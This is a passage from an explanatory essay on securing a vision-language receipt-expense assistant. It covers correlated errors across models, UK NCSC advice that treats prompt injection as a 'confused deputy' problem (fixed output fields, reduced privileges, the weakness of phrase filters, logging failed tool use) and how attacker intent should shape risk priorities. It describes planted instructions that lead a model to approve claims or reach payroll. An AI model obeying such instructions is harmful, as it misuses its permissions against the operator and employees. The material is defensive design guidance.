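Choosing a model from another family helps only somewhat, because models from different families still make many of the same errors. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 open VLMs and found an average error correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. The 17 models together provided about as much information as three independent ones. Hou and colleagues compared pairs of small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Both models in a pair got wrong 32% to 37% of the questions that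 at least one consistently got wrong. At that rate, two models that each missed 100 questions would have about 50 of them in common. When both models failed, their failures were of the same type 71% to 76% of the time.

*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low correlations between VLMs with different architectures on college-level questions, so the benefit depends on the models and the task. None of these studies measured rare errors on receipts, so an operator should count how often its pair of models returns the same wrong total on its own receipts. If both models are wrong but return different totals, such as 78.00 and 16.00, the software can send the receipt to a person.

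Combining more models does not guarantee a better answer either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models on a text-only legal test was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Copies are even weaker against an attacker, because an altered image that fools one copy will normally fool the other. A separate source of information is a better check. If the employee paid by company card, the bank's record shows 18.00 whatever the photo shows. Comparing the two would catch misreadings caused by glare or an altered image, as well as receipts for invented purchases, but it cannot help with cash payments.

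### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's guidance of December 2025 assumes that some planted instructions will succeed. In it, David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage.

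His main advice is to put safeguards in ordinary software that no prompt can change. The expense model could return only a total, a date and the name of the café, and a fixed program could then decide whether to pay. A command to approve the claim would fail because the model could not return an approval. An attacker could still get the model to report 78.00, since that is a valid total, so the limits on unreviewed payments remain necessary.

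David C also recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to those of that person. The operator would let a café state what a meal cost, but would not let it read other employees' claims or send emails from the finance department, so the model should not be able to do either while reading the café's receipt.

He warns against relying on filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. Marking outside text as data can make attacks harder but doesn't stop them all. He also advises logging the model's failed attempts to use other software, because attackers usually need to refine an attack before it works. If a model that should only read receipts tries to open the payroll system, the operator has reason to investigate even though the attempt failed.

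### Whether intent should affect priority

An operator with a limited budget has to decide which failures to address first. One view is that only harm should matter. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, favors analyzing safety and security together. This suits the expense assistant because its operator can change the payment software but not claimants' motives, and may never learn why a particular payment was wrong. Starting from the loss also directs attention to controls that work whatever the cause, such as a second person's approval.

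Expected harm depends partly on the probability of an attack, which attackers can change. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) responds to Ezell and colleagues, who had treated estimates of terrorism risk as fundamentally similar to those for natural hazards. It gives an example in which attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Without a defense, either attack kills a million people if it succeeds. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or the deaths from each to 200,000.

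A defender using a conventional analysis expects attack B and spends the whole budget defending against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, they choose B 60% of the time and A otherwise. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the budget saves 576,000. A dishonest claimant can similarly submit a few small claims to see what the assistant pays.

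In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) associate attacks with worst-case analysis, because an attacker may be able to trigger a rare failure at will. They also warn that a team focused on attackers may reject a simple measure because a determined attacker could get around it, even if it would prevent many accidents. One such measure is prompting users to retake photos of receipts with glare.

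Supporters of the harm-only view can reply that a good estimate of harm should include how attackers will respond. This is compatible with Brown and Cox's advice to choose the defense with the smallest expected loss under the worst attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows. Priorities still depend on harm, but the operator has to estimate the harm from an attacker differently from the harm caused by glare.

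A pure worst-case approach would have its own drawback, because an imagined attack can nearly always look worse than a measured accident rate. In the receipt example, the attack has a higher expected cost than the accidents if its yearly probability is above about 7%. Few operators could confidently say whether that probability is 3% or 30%, and it may rise quickly once a successful claimant tells colleagues. It therefore makes sense to limit the possible loss first. With an expected loss of 600 euros per dishonest account, it would take four such accounts to exceed the cost of a year of accidental errors. The operator can then compare the remaining risks by harm without precisely forecasting what attackers will do.

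If a hospital system misreads 18 units of insulin as 78, a payment limit cannot contain the harm, so a nurse or pharmacist has to check every dose against the original prescription before a patient receives it. If the hospital can't provide that check, a language model may be the wrong tool, as David C advises for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.
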